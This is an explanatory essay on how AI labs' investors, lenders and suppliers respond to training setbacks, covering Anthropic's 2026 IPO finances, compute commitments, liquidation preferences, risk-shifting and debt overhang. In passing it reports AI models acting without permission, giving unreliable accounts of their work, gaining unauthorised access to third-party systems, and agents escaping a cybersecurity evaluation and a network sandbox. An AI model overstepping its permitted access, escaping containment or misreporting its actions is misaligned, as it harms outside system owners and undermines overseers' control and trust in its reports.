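# Why investors keep funding, or stop funding, risky AI training after a setback

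## What is a setback, and what do a lab's investors own?

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. A lab makes a new model in a training run, which takes weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialised chips. During the run, software adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model does well on its training data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Costs had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a pace that would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. Labs raise much of this money from venture capital funds, cloud and chip companies, lenders and, lately, the stock market.

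A setback is any event that lowers the expected value of a lab's current plan or raises the plan's known danger. The lab then has to choose whether to fund the next training run, change it, delay it or stop, and its backers have to choose whether to pay. This is the continuation decision. Which outcome the backers want depends on the kind of setback and on what they own.

### Three kinds of setback

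In a performance setback, the lab gets less capability than it paid for. The training run may become unstable and fail, or it may finish and produce a model that customers like less than a rival's. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its revised prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", Financial Express reported. A failed run wastes money and weeks of work. A disappointing model can cost the lab money for longer, because new releases drive customer usage and revenue, according to an earlier draft of the prospectus that Reuters reviewed and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* summarised. Anthropic seems to have had a mild setback of this kind in the third quarter of 2026. Its revenue still grew by about 45% in three months, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz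 (thezvi) thought this weak by the company's standards in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and pointed to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. Such setbacks lower expected profit and mostly hurt the people who paid for the model.

A safety setback is news about danger: an incident, or a model that fails an alignment test (a check on whether it behaves as its developers and users intend). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. An unsafe model is not necessarily a bad product. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, relaying details obtained by the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It also sometimes pressed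 on without asking permission and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Some customers might well have paid more for it anyway. OpenAI lost the revenue from an October launch because it chose to withhold the model, and a different company could have released it.

So a safety setback may leave profit intact while raising the danger to other people. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to third parties. The owners of those systems had to deal with the intrusions, while Anthropic's shareholders faced, at most, damage to the company's reputation. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a standard market failure, in which many of the harms fall on outsiders and companies therefore have too little reason to spend money preventing them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that firms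 capture the private gains of frontier development and ignore the costs of catastrophic risk when making release and scaling decisions. That looks too strong for OpenAI's release decision in September, when it gave up a launch, but closer to accurate for scaling, since OpenAI went on refining the underlying model.

The last kind of setback is outside intervention. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The controls lasted until 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. An order like this interrupts revenue immediately, even if the model is no more dangerous than people had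 thought. Anthropic maintained that officials had evidence of only a narrow way around its safeguards, and that other public models could also find the minor software flaws it exposed. If that is right, investors learned far more about politics from the episode than about the model.

An intervention can be unrelated to the next training run. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Financial Express reported that government contracts brought in under 2% of Anthropic's revenue, though the company warned that the label could also affect commercial customers and partners.

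A setback can be of more than one kind. When one of OpenAI's agents (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused similar work, so a safety problem led directly to lost training time. The distinction still matters for predicting what investors will do. An investor who looks only at expected returns has a reason to react to a weak model, but may have no reason to react to a dangerous one until a customer, a court or a regulator makes the danger costly.

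### What the backers own

A lab's backers hold quite different kinds of stakes. The simplest is the common share, which founders and employees typically hold. It carries a residual claim, the right to whatever is left after every other claimant has collected, so common shareholders can do very well or get nothing.

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry a liquidation preference. Cooley GO's *Liquidation Preference*, from the law firm Cooley, explains that this right lets investors take their capital back in a liquidation before founders, managers and employees receive anything. "Liquidation" here also includes the sale of a company. According to the law firm MoFo, the company usually pays wages and debts first, preferred shareholders then receive some multiple of their original investment, and common shareholders divide the rest. A "1x" preference returns the amount originally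 invested. Preferred shareholders can also convert to common shares, and do so when that pays more, as it would in a large stock market flotation, according to Holloway's *Downstream Consequences*.

Lenders and bondholders are owed a fixed sum plus interest. They get no more than that if the lab succeeds, but they are paid before shareholders if it fails. Priority is the order in which claimants are paid when there isn't enough money for everyone. In American bankruptcy, according to FindLaw, secured creditors, whose loans are backed by specific assets, are paid first, followed by unsecured creditors such as suppliers and bondholders, and then owners.

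A convertible note starts as a loan and can turn into shares, often at a later funding round. Its holder ranks with the lenders until the note converts and with the shareholders afterward, so the same investor can want different things from a lab depending on whether bad news comes before or after conversion. Conversion can also leave the investor with a liquidation preference larger than the amount invested, which Holloway calls liquidation overhang.

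Labs also make compute commitments, which are long-term contracts to buy or rent computing power. Where a lab has to pay whether or not it uses the chips, the contract works much like debt, because a fixed sum falls due however the models turn out. Anthropic has promised to spend set amounts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", in wording that thezvi reproduces. About 80% of its compute commitments are either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters figures in *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Unlike a borrower, who has usually spent the loan already, a lab that keeps paying keeps receiving valuable computing power.

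To see how the claims fit together, suppose a company owes 100. Its preferred shareholders invested 80 with a 1x preference and can convert into a quarter of the common shares. Nobody knows yet what the company will be worth.

| Value of the company | Lenders receive | Preferred shareholders receive | Common shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 100 | 80 | 120 |

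If a company is worth V and owes D, its lenders receive the smaller of V and D. Shareholders as a group receive V − D, or zero if that is negative. At a value of 300, the preferred shareholders keep their preference of 80, because a quarter of the 200 left after the debt of 100 is only 50. They would convert once the company was worth more than 420, when a quarter of what remains after the debt exceeds 80.

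The zeros come from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested. When the company is worth 50, it falls 50 short of its debts, and the lenders cannot collect the difference from the shareholders. Generally, no one else can either. Suppose the company worth 300 had also done 1,000 of damage to strangers, and a court ordered it to compensate them in full. Lenders and victims would have claims of 1,100 on assets of 300, so 800 would go unpaid. The shareholders would lose their stake but owe nothing more. Insurance might cover such a gap after an ordinary accident, but Anthropic has told investors that the damages from a catastrophic one could be too large for it to insure against, according to the Wall Street Journal's reading of the filing, as reported in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

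As the table shows, if the company is worth 100 today, its shareholders lose nothing when its value drops to 50 and gain 200 when it rises to 300. This imbalance leads to risk-shifting, which means choosing a riskier project because the owners keep the gains while others bear part of the losses. How strongly this applies to a real lab depends on how close the lab's value is to what it owes.

### The continuation decision

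A lab spends money on a plan, then receives news about it. The lab needs more money to continue, so it asks its backers or, if it has enough cash in the bank, decides for itself whether to keep funding the plan.

In a hypothetical example, a lab has spent $400 million on preparatory work for a new model. It initially estimated a 60% chance of success, and success would be worth $2 billion. A disappointing pilot run then lowers the estimate to 30%. The question is whether anyone should pay another $500 million for the full run.

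The benchmark is to fund the run only if its expected gain, counting harm to everyone, exceeds its cost. Here the expected gain is 30% of $2 billion, or $600 million, and the cost is $500 million, so the run should go ahead even though its chance of success has halved. If the chance had dropped to 20%, the expected gain would be $400 million and the run should not go ahead. Neither calculation includes the $400 million already spent.

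Suppose the lab then has a safety setback, in which tests on the pilot model suggest a 1% chance that the finished model does $20 billion of damage to outsiders. That is an expected harm of $200 million, which reduces the run's value to everyone combined from $600 million to $400 million, less than its $500 million cost. But shareholders who expect to bear little of the damage would still fund the run, because they leave out the $200 million and compare $600 million with $500 million.

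The rule is standard in public-sector economics. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's guidance for appraising government proposals, tells officials to count costs and benefits to society, not just to their own organisation, and to ignore sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered. It defines society as UK residents, but the benchmark for AI training has to be wider because the harm could cross borders. Private labs have no duty to follow this benchmark, so it is useful for judging their decisions but not for predicting them.

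It is much easier to state than to apply, because nobody can currently estimate a number like the 1% in the example with confidence. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid particular harmful behaviours. Two honest people could put the figure at 0.1% and 5% and reach opposite conclusions about the same run.

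Continuing after bad news is often right. Having wasted $400 million is no reason to quit, though people usually bring up sunk costs to warn against throwing good money after bad. *The Green Book 2026* reminds officials that resources they have already paid for still have an opportunity cost, the value of their next best use. This applies to compute commitments. If a lab must pay for its chips regardless, the fee is sunk, and the true cost of using them for training is what they could have earned serving customers or, if the contract allows it, on resale. That cost may be far below the contract price when demand for computing power is weak, which makes continuing cheap, but it may exceed the contract price when chips are scarce.

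Labs also learn from failed experiments, and most of the computing used to develop a model goes to exploration. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final runs behind released models accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to work such as trial runs at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are rough estimates, and the spending on experiments includes successful ones as well as failures.

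*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) counts 1,472 failed runs in one lab's work on a speech model, Moshi. Together they used about a tenth of the development computing, and only four took more than one GPU-year, the work of a single AI chip for a year. For a developer on that scale, a failed run is routine and usually uses little computing. The figures don't measure how much the developers learned from each failure, and they are a poor guide to what happens when a frontier lab's main run goes wrong after months.

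A plan that fails the simple sum can still be worthwhile if the lab can first learn more about whether it will work. Leaving the safety problem aside, the lab with a 20% chance of success loses $100 million on average if it starts the $500 million run straight away. If a $50 million test could show for certain whether the full run would work, the lab would stop after the test four times in five, losing $50 million, and otherwise go ahead and make $1.45 billion after paying for both the test and the run. On average it would gain $250 million. Real tests are less conclusive, but the example shows why the options should include changing or delaying a run as well as approving or rejecting it.

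The same reasoning needs more care after a safety setback, because the experiment itself may be dangerous. Digital Trends described a case in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any judgment of whether that test was worth running should also count the harm to outsiders.

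## Who would lose money if a frontier lab failed?

A lab fails financially when it cannot pay its bills and nobody will lend it money or invest more in it. Anthropic is the easiest lab to examine, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and the other leading labs are part of larger companies.

### Anthropic's cash and its lenders

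Anthropic is far from running out of money. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to prospectus figures that thezvi quotes. It had therefore used only about $9 billion of investors' money, net.

The stock market listing then brought in far more. The public share sale totaled $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic's closing notice, as restated in overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to business partners. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) lists Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft among them. In total, Anthropic raised nearly $118 billion before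 fees, on top of the roughly $132 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

Anthropic has little ordinary debt. At the end of June it owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). In September a group of banks gave it a $15 billion credit line, backed by guarantees and collateral. If Anthropic borrowed on that line, the banks would have first claim on the collateral.

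Amazon's notes show how little a lender's right to be repaid before shareholders can matter when a company is doing well. According to *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026), the notes could convert into 1.84 billion shares, which would be worth about $153 billion at the offer price of $83. Amazon would do better by keeping the notes than by converting them only if the share price fell below about $3.40, so it has nearly the same interest in Anthropic's success as a shareholder, whether or not it has converted yet.

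The notes also account for most of Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the shares its noteholders can claim become more valuable, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss to the company. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributed $72.4 billion of the loss to such changes, which involved no cash payments.

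Bond investors are still wary. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA) rated Anthropic BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade. Fund managers expect similar ratings from the three largest agencies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026), even though the stock market valued the company at about $1.18 trillion. Both judgments can be right, because growth could make a higher chance of ruin worthwhile for shareholders, but bondholders don't share in that growth. thezvi adds that the stock and the bond would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor choosing between them therefore has no reason to consider that outcome.

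### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

Published figures for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion, mostly because they have different dates and include different contracts.

On 29 September Reuters reported, from a confidential draft of the prospectus, that Anthropic's contracts with six partners total at least $518 billion (carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*). The partners are Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion), Broadcom ($161.2 billion), xAI (up to $84.5 billion) and the chipmaker AMD (about $20 billion). For the first four, Anthropic either cannot cancel unless the partner defaults or seriously breaches the contract, or must pay regardless of how much it uses. Those four contracts come to $413.7 billion, which accounts for Reuters' estimate that about 80% of the money is hard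 to escape.

The Wall Street Journal's figure of about $450 billion, which thezvi quotes, covers mostly non-cancellable cloud computing agreements lasting seven to ten years. It seems to exclude the Broadcom equipment leases. What the $417 billion figure covers is less clear. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), summarising Fortune, dated it to the end of 2025, but Anthropic signed several of its largest contracts after that. It may cover only leases that had not yet begun.

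Anthropic left the total value of its computing contracts blank in its first public filing, on 26 October, so journalists added them up. MarketWatch got $807 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) got roughly $800 billion. The large named contracts then came to only about $637 billion. Adding the AMD deal and the top of Anthropic's $125–150 billion estimate for further Google-designed chips gives $807 billion, so MarketWatch probably included capacity that Anthropic expected to buy but had not yet committed to. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) rightly warned against treating the total as a fixed liability.

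Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in spending commitments on 2 November and raised the total to $900.9 billion eight days later. The first figure covers purchase commitments and leases signed both before and after 30 September, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). It excludes the further Google-designed chips. About $213.8 billion of it is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). Anthropic would struggle to get out of the remaining $682 billion or so.

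| Figure | Made public in 2026 | What it covers | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | Six partners | About 80% is non-cancellable or payable regardless of use |
| About $450 billion | Before 26 October | Cloud agreements | Mostly not |
| $417 billion | October | Some compute agreements, perhaps only leases yet to begin | Unclear |
| About $800 billion | From 26 October | Outsiders' sums, probably with some capacity not yet under contract | Varies by contract |
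| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's total of purchase commitments and leases | $213.8 billion is terminable or conditional |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated | Similar |

Some of the rise was real. Between the September draft and the November amendment, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google grew from $111.1 billion to $121.3 billion, and the ceiling on its contracts with xAI's parent, SpaceX, rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.

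When Anthropic's payments fall due matters more than their total. It must pay $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, which it could cover from cash alone. In total, about $447.5 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $116 billion a year after the first year. Anthropic's revenue in October was running at an annual rate of $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and it also has staff and other costs to pay. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concluded that the company needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup this spending. If growth stalls, Anthropic would probably run into trouble towards the end of the decade rather than in 2027.

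Because Anthropic owes its minimum payments either way, cancelling a run after a safety setback would save little cash. But it would free up chips for customers, who have wanted more computing power than Anthropic could supply. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity because demand had outgrown its contracts. A short pause might therefore cost little. A long halt to all training would cost more. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took less than a third of the computing bill in the first half of 2026, so customers would have to buy several times as much computing power to keep all the chips busy.

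### Lenders and guarantors outside the company

If Anthropic went bankrupt, it could generally abandon unfinished contracts and leave its suppliers with unsecured claims for damages. A cloud company's loss would depend on whether it could find another customer for the capacity. Chip leases are more complicated because other companies have borrowed money to buy equipment for Anthropic.

In October 2026 Blackstone and three banks announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. About $43.5 billion of it is senior loans, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026), and the rest is junior loans. Observer's *Why Blackstone's President Jon Gray Compares A.I. Chips to Airplanes* (2026) reported that Blackstone's funds took $9 billion of the junior debt at a yield above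 10%. Two Anthropic subsidiaries signed the five-year leases, and Anthropic guaranteed the rent.

Broadcom has promised that if Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount still owed on the lease, it will pay the shortfall below that 72.5%. Observer gives the example of $100 still owed and a sale at $60, which would cost Broadcom $12.50. If the outstanding loans were also $100, with the original split of $69 from senior lenders and $31 from junior lenders, the senior lenders would be repaid in full. The junior lenders would get at most $3.50, plus whatever they could recover from Anthropic under its guarantee.

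Anthropic's shareholders would absorb losses first, then the junior lenders, then Broadcom. The senior lenders would lose money only if Broadcom could not pay. Broadcom estimates that it could owe as much as $43 billion once all the equipment is in place. It had already agreed to cover up to $29 billion of an earlier $35 billion deal. Google also has a stake in that earlier deal because it guaranteed the lease payments at the five data centres where Anthropic will use the chips, according to The Straits Times' *Google’s backstops underpin $45 billion chip deal for Anthropic* (2026; the title's figure is in Singapore dollars).

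Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, thinks lenders give too little credit to the resale value of chips. He points to Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026 and whose planes have begun to go to new operators. His view seems reasonable if Anthropic fails because rivals have better models, since the rivals would probably want its chips. It is much less reassuring if demand for AI disappoints everywhere, because the chips would lose value just as the lenders had to sell them. These chips are also Google designs, which fewer companies use than Nvidia's, so they would be harder to lease again, as KBRA's Andrew Giudici noted in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026).

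### Circular financing

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders. Critics call this circular financing, because a supplier invests in a lab and the lab buys the supplier's products.

Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends the money on the company's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. The chip company has spent a net $4 billion for shares priced at $10 billion, and it can also report $10 billion of sales. An ordinary fund would have paid the full $10 billion for the same shares, so the chip company can accept weaker prospects for the lab than the fund could.

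Anthropic's "circular" deals with Amazon and Google are less circular than the name implies. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google about $23 billion, according to Alba and colleagues. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and $121.3 billion with Google. Even if both companies invest everything they have conditionally offered, most of the money for that spending will have to come from customers and other investors.

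The cloud companies also resell Anthropic's models, and these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic failed, Amazon and Google would each lose the value of their Anthropic shares, a very large customer and their resale fees. Google might also have to honour its lease guarantees. A fund that holds only shares has less at stake. These ties could also spread the damage from a failure. According to UA.News, Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, said supplier guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

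### What unlocks the next payment?

Backers have promised Anthropic more money than they have handed over, and much of it comes with conditions. The known ones concern commercial progress, equipment or credit quality:

- Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic meets computing-capacity milestones, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*.
- Google has tied up to $20 billion to performance targets. It also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic listed, which would count against the total.
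- AMD has agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock. It has linked part of its funding to leases or to its equipment entering service, and so has Google.
- Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes in place of cash rent on its equipment.
- The banks behind the $15 billion credit line will give up their guarantees and collateral if two of the three main agencies rate Anthropic investment grade.

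None of the known conditions concerns safety, but Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts it filed. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) lists Google's revenue targets and the capacity units behind Amazon's milestones among the missing details. The redacted parts could include a safety condition, though a company that wanted to impress cautious investors would have had good reason to publicise one.

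Broadcom's terms could slightly penalise caution. The notes Anthropic can use to pay its rent normally carry 9% interest, but those issued while it is missing certain revenue conditions carry 13%. They may also convert into shares at 85% of the market price. If Anthropic withheld a dangerous model, missed the conditions as a result and paid its rent with $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would add $400 million of interest in the first year. Anthropic could easily afford that, and the thresholds may be low enough that delaying one model would never trigger them. But the contract has no similar penalty for releasing a dangerous model that sells well.

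### OpenAI and the labs with parents

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The largest contributors were Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. They joined two bigger shareholders, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Each held roughly a quarter of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. Amazon said it would pay $15 billion of its $50 billion upfront and the rest once OpenAI met certain conditions. These reportedly included a stock market listing or achieving artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Tying payment to artificial general intelligence would reward OpenAI for pressing ahead.

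OpenAI raised a further $11 billion in the autumn at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record-breaking IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). It has not published a prospectus, so outsiders can't compare its cash with its debts as precisely as they can Anthropic's. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* reported that OpenAI had a $300 billion contract with Oracle, a software and cloud company, and had increased its commitment to Amazon by $100 billion. It also reported that Oracle's share price had fallen 45% since the previous September. Other things may have contributed to that fall, but a supplier's shareholders can evidently lose money on a lab's commitments long before the lab fails.

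Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI in February 2026, so SpaceX's shareholders now bear the lab's losses as well as sharing the profits from satellites and launches. xAI already had debts, including $5 billion of secured notes and loans that Morgan Stanley arranged in 2025. SpaceX has since raised $75 billion in its June listing and sold $25 billion of investment-grade bonds. The bonds' price fell so quickly that it stunned lenders, The Business Times reported. In November, Apollo and Goldman Sachs said they had increased a separate financing for SpaceX's Nvidia chips to about $44 billion.

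SpaceX also rents its chips to xAI's rivals. Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). This supports Gray's view that chip owners can find a second customer, so a weak xAI model need not leave SpaceX with idle hardware. That protection may not last, because Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from March 2027, and a setback at Anthropic could then cost SpaceX this income.

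Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have no separate investors. Their parent companies pay for training mainly with cash from advertising and other businesses. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) reported that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta expected to invest a total of about $725 billion in 2026. Even these companies may want outside money, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Still, a failed model at either lab would reduce the parent's profit without putting it near bankruptcy, so shareholders would bear essentially all of the loss and lenders would be almost unaffected.

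At Anthropic, no one would currently absorb losses before the public shareholders. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic gave its public shares the same economic rights as the non-voting shares held mainly by business partners. Someone who bought at the listing would therefore lose the same amount per share as Google.

| Lab | Cash | Fixed obligations | First to bear losses |
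|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $250 billion, adding November's share sales to September's holdings | $900.9 billion to 2045, a little under a quarter of it terminable or conditional | Its shareholders, including the public, staff, Amazon and Google |
| OpenAI | Not published; raised $122 billion in March 2026 | At least $400 billion to Oracle and Amazon | Its shareholders, including Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation and SoftBank |
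| xAI | SpaceX's, including $75 billion from its June listing | SpaceX's, including $25 billion of bonds and about $44 billion of chip financing | SpaceX's shareholders |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's cash and continuing profits | Alphabet's | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta | Meta's cash and continuing profits | Meta's | Meta's shareholders |

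## Why can a setback make a riskier training run more attractive?

Shareholders bear losses first at every frontier lab, so bad news often makes them more careful. But when a company's value falls close to what it owes, its shareholders have little left to lose. A gamble that looked foolish a month earlier can then become their best option, even though it leaves everyone combined worse off. Economists explained why in the 1970s for ordinary companies with lenders. Part of their reasoning also applies to a lab without lenders if its failures can hurt outsiders.

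### What shareholders gain from a wider spread

If a company is worth V and owes D, its shareholders receive max(V − D, 0), so they get every dollar of value above the debt and nothing if the company is worth less than it owes.

Two hypothetical companies each owe lenders 100. One will certainly be worth 100, and the other is equally likely to be worth 50 or 150. The average value is the same, but shareholders expect 0 from the first company and 25 from the second, while lenders expect 100 from the first and 75 from the second. The wider spread creates no value and moves 25 from lenders to shareholders. If the first company were certain to be worth 200 and the second equally likely to be worth 150 or 250, lenders would be repaid in full in every case and shareholders would expect 100 from either company. Spread helps shareholders only when some of the possible outcomes fall short of the debt.

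Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, treated shares in an indebted company as a call option, a right to buy something later at a fixed price. When the debt falls due, shareholders can in effect buy the company back from its lenders by repaying the debt, or walk away if the company is worth less than they owe. The option is worth more when the company's value swings more widely. They compared the owner's position to playing poker with borrowed money while risking only a very small stake of their own. They argued that this is why nobody will lend $100 million to a business whose owner has put in $10,000.

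In their main example, an owner promises lenders a low-risk project, sells them bonds and then switches to a high-risk one. The switch can benefit shareholders even if it makes the company less valuable, because they gain whatever the lenders lose, minus the fall in the company's total value.

### A lab before and after a setback

Suppose a lab owes 100 and has two plans. The cautious plan would leave the lab worth 150. The risky training run has a 20% chance of leaving it worth 310 and otherwise leaves it worth 80. Then a setback lowers all three outcomes by 60.

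| | Expected total value | Lenders expect | Shareholders expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the setback, cautious plan | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Before the setback, risky run | 126 | 84 | 42 |
| After the setback, cautious plan | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| After the setback, risky run | 66 | 36 | 30 |

Before the setback, shareholders prefer the cautious plan, which is worth 50 to them, over the risky run, which is worth 42. Afterwards, the cautious plan no longer covers the debt, so it leaves them nothing. The risky run still has a 20% chance of leaving them 150, an expected value of 30. They now prefer the risky run, even though it is worth less than the cautious plan to shareholders and lenders combined.

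The run wastes 24 with or without the setback, but the setback changes who bears that loss. Before the setback, choosing the run would cost lenders 16 and shareholders the other 8. Afterwards, it would cost lenders 54, 30 more than the total loss, and shareholders would gain the difference.

If the lab had no debt, its shareholders would own its full value, which would be 90 with caution and 66 with the riskier run, so they would choose caution. They would also have chosen caution before the setback, when the values were 150 and 126.

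Shareholders can start to favour the riskier run while the lab is still solvent and its accounts look sound. With these numbers, they switch as soon as the setback is larger than 10, when the cautious plan is still worth almost 140 and would repay the lenders in full.

A real setback is unlikely to lower every outcome equally. A disappointing model might badly hurt current sales but provide little evidence about the prospects of a new approach. Switching to the new approach could then be right for everyone, so a bolder plan after bad news is not in itself evidence of risk-shifting.

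An old objection is that the conflict matters little in practice. The finance economists Fama and Miller argued in 1972 that investments worth more than they cost generally help both shareholders and lenders, because they raise the share price and make the debt safer. Jensen and Meckling answered that the size of the conflict was an empirical question, and that shareholders could sometimes gain from projects that reduced the company's total value.

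Lenders who expect the owner to gamble will pay less for the company's bonds, so the owner bears the cost in advance. That gives the owner a reason to offer covenants, which are promises in the loan contract that restrict what the company can do. But Jensen and Meckling thought that, to protect lenders fully, covenants would have to cover most of the business, including how risky its projects could be, and that lenders would almost have to run the company themselves. This seems at least as true of a lab. A loan contract could cap the computing power used in a training run, but specifying an acceptable chance that the run fails or causes harm would be much harder.

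### Refusing to pay for a good plan

Debt can also stop shareholders from paying for a worthwhile investment. Myers (1976) described this problem, now known as debt overhang, in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, the working version of his now-standard 1977 article. Suppose a company's only asset is the chance to make one investment, which costs I and creates an asset worth V. The investment is worth making if V is greater than I. But if the company already owes its lenders P, due after the investment decision, shareholders will put up the money only if V is greater than I + P.

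The lab in the example would face a version of this problem after its setback. Its cautious plan is worth 90 and it owes 100. Suppose that repairing the disappointing model would cost 20 and raise the lab's value from 90 to 115. The repair should go ahead, because it would add more value than it costs. But shareholders who paid for it would get back only 15, because the first 100 would go to the lenders. The repair would probably not happen, because the shareholders would lose 5 while the lenders gained 10.

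The same shareholders would pay 20 towards the risky run, because their share of it is worth 30. So debt overhang would discourage shareholders from funding work that mainly benefits lenders, but it would not make this lab cautious in general, because they would still be willing to fund a long shot. Some safety work probably resembles the repair, since it makes failure less likely without making success more profitable.

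Myers doubted that a contract could solve this. Limited liability means that lenders can't force shareholders to put in more money. Managers also estimate the project's value themselves, and could give a low estimate when investing would benefit only the lenders. The company could set the money aside in advance, but then it would have to invest even if the project turned out to be bad. A heavily indebted company also can't always borrow more by offering more interest, because its shareholders abandon more projects when the promised payment is larger. Past a certain point, promising more reduces the total amount that lenders will lend.

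Debt can cause this distortion only if it falls due after the investment decision. If it falls due before, either shareholders pay it off or the lenders take over and make the investment themselves. Many of the large labs' compute commitments run well into the 2030s, so they will outlast a long series of training decisions.

### Who should decide after bad results?

Risk-shifting by a company near failure is called gambling for resurrection, an idea that came out of banking. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) cites the economist Edward Kane's 1989 work on banks whose debts exceeded their assets and that hoped one successful bet would make them solvent again.

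Dewatripont and Tirole (1994), in *A Theory of Debt and Equity*, connected the problem to control with a theory of how the returns on a claim shape its holder's wish to intervene in management. A later version, *Macroeconomic Shocks and Banking Regulation* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2012), gives whoever controls a bank three choices after its short-term results come in: sell up, continue or gamble.

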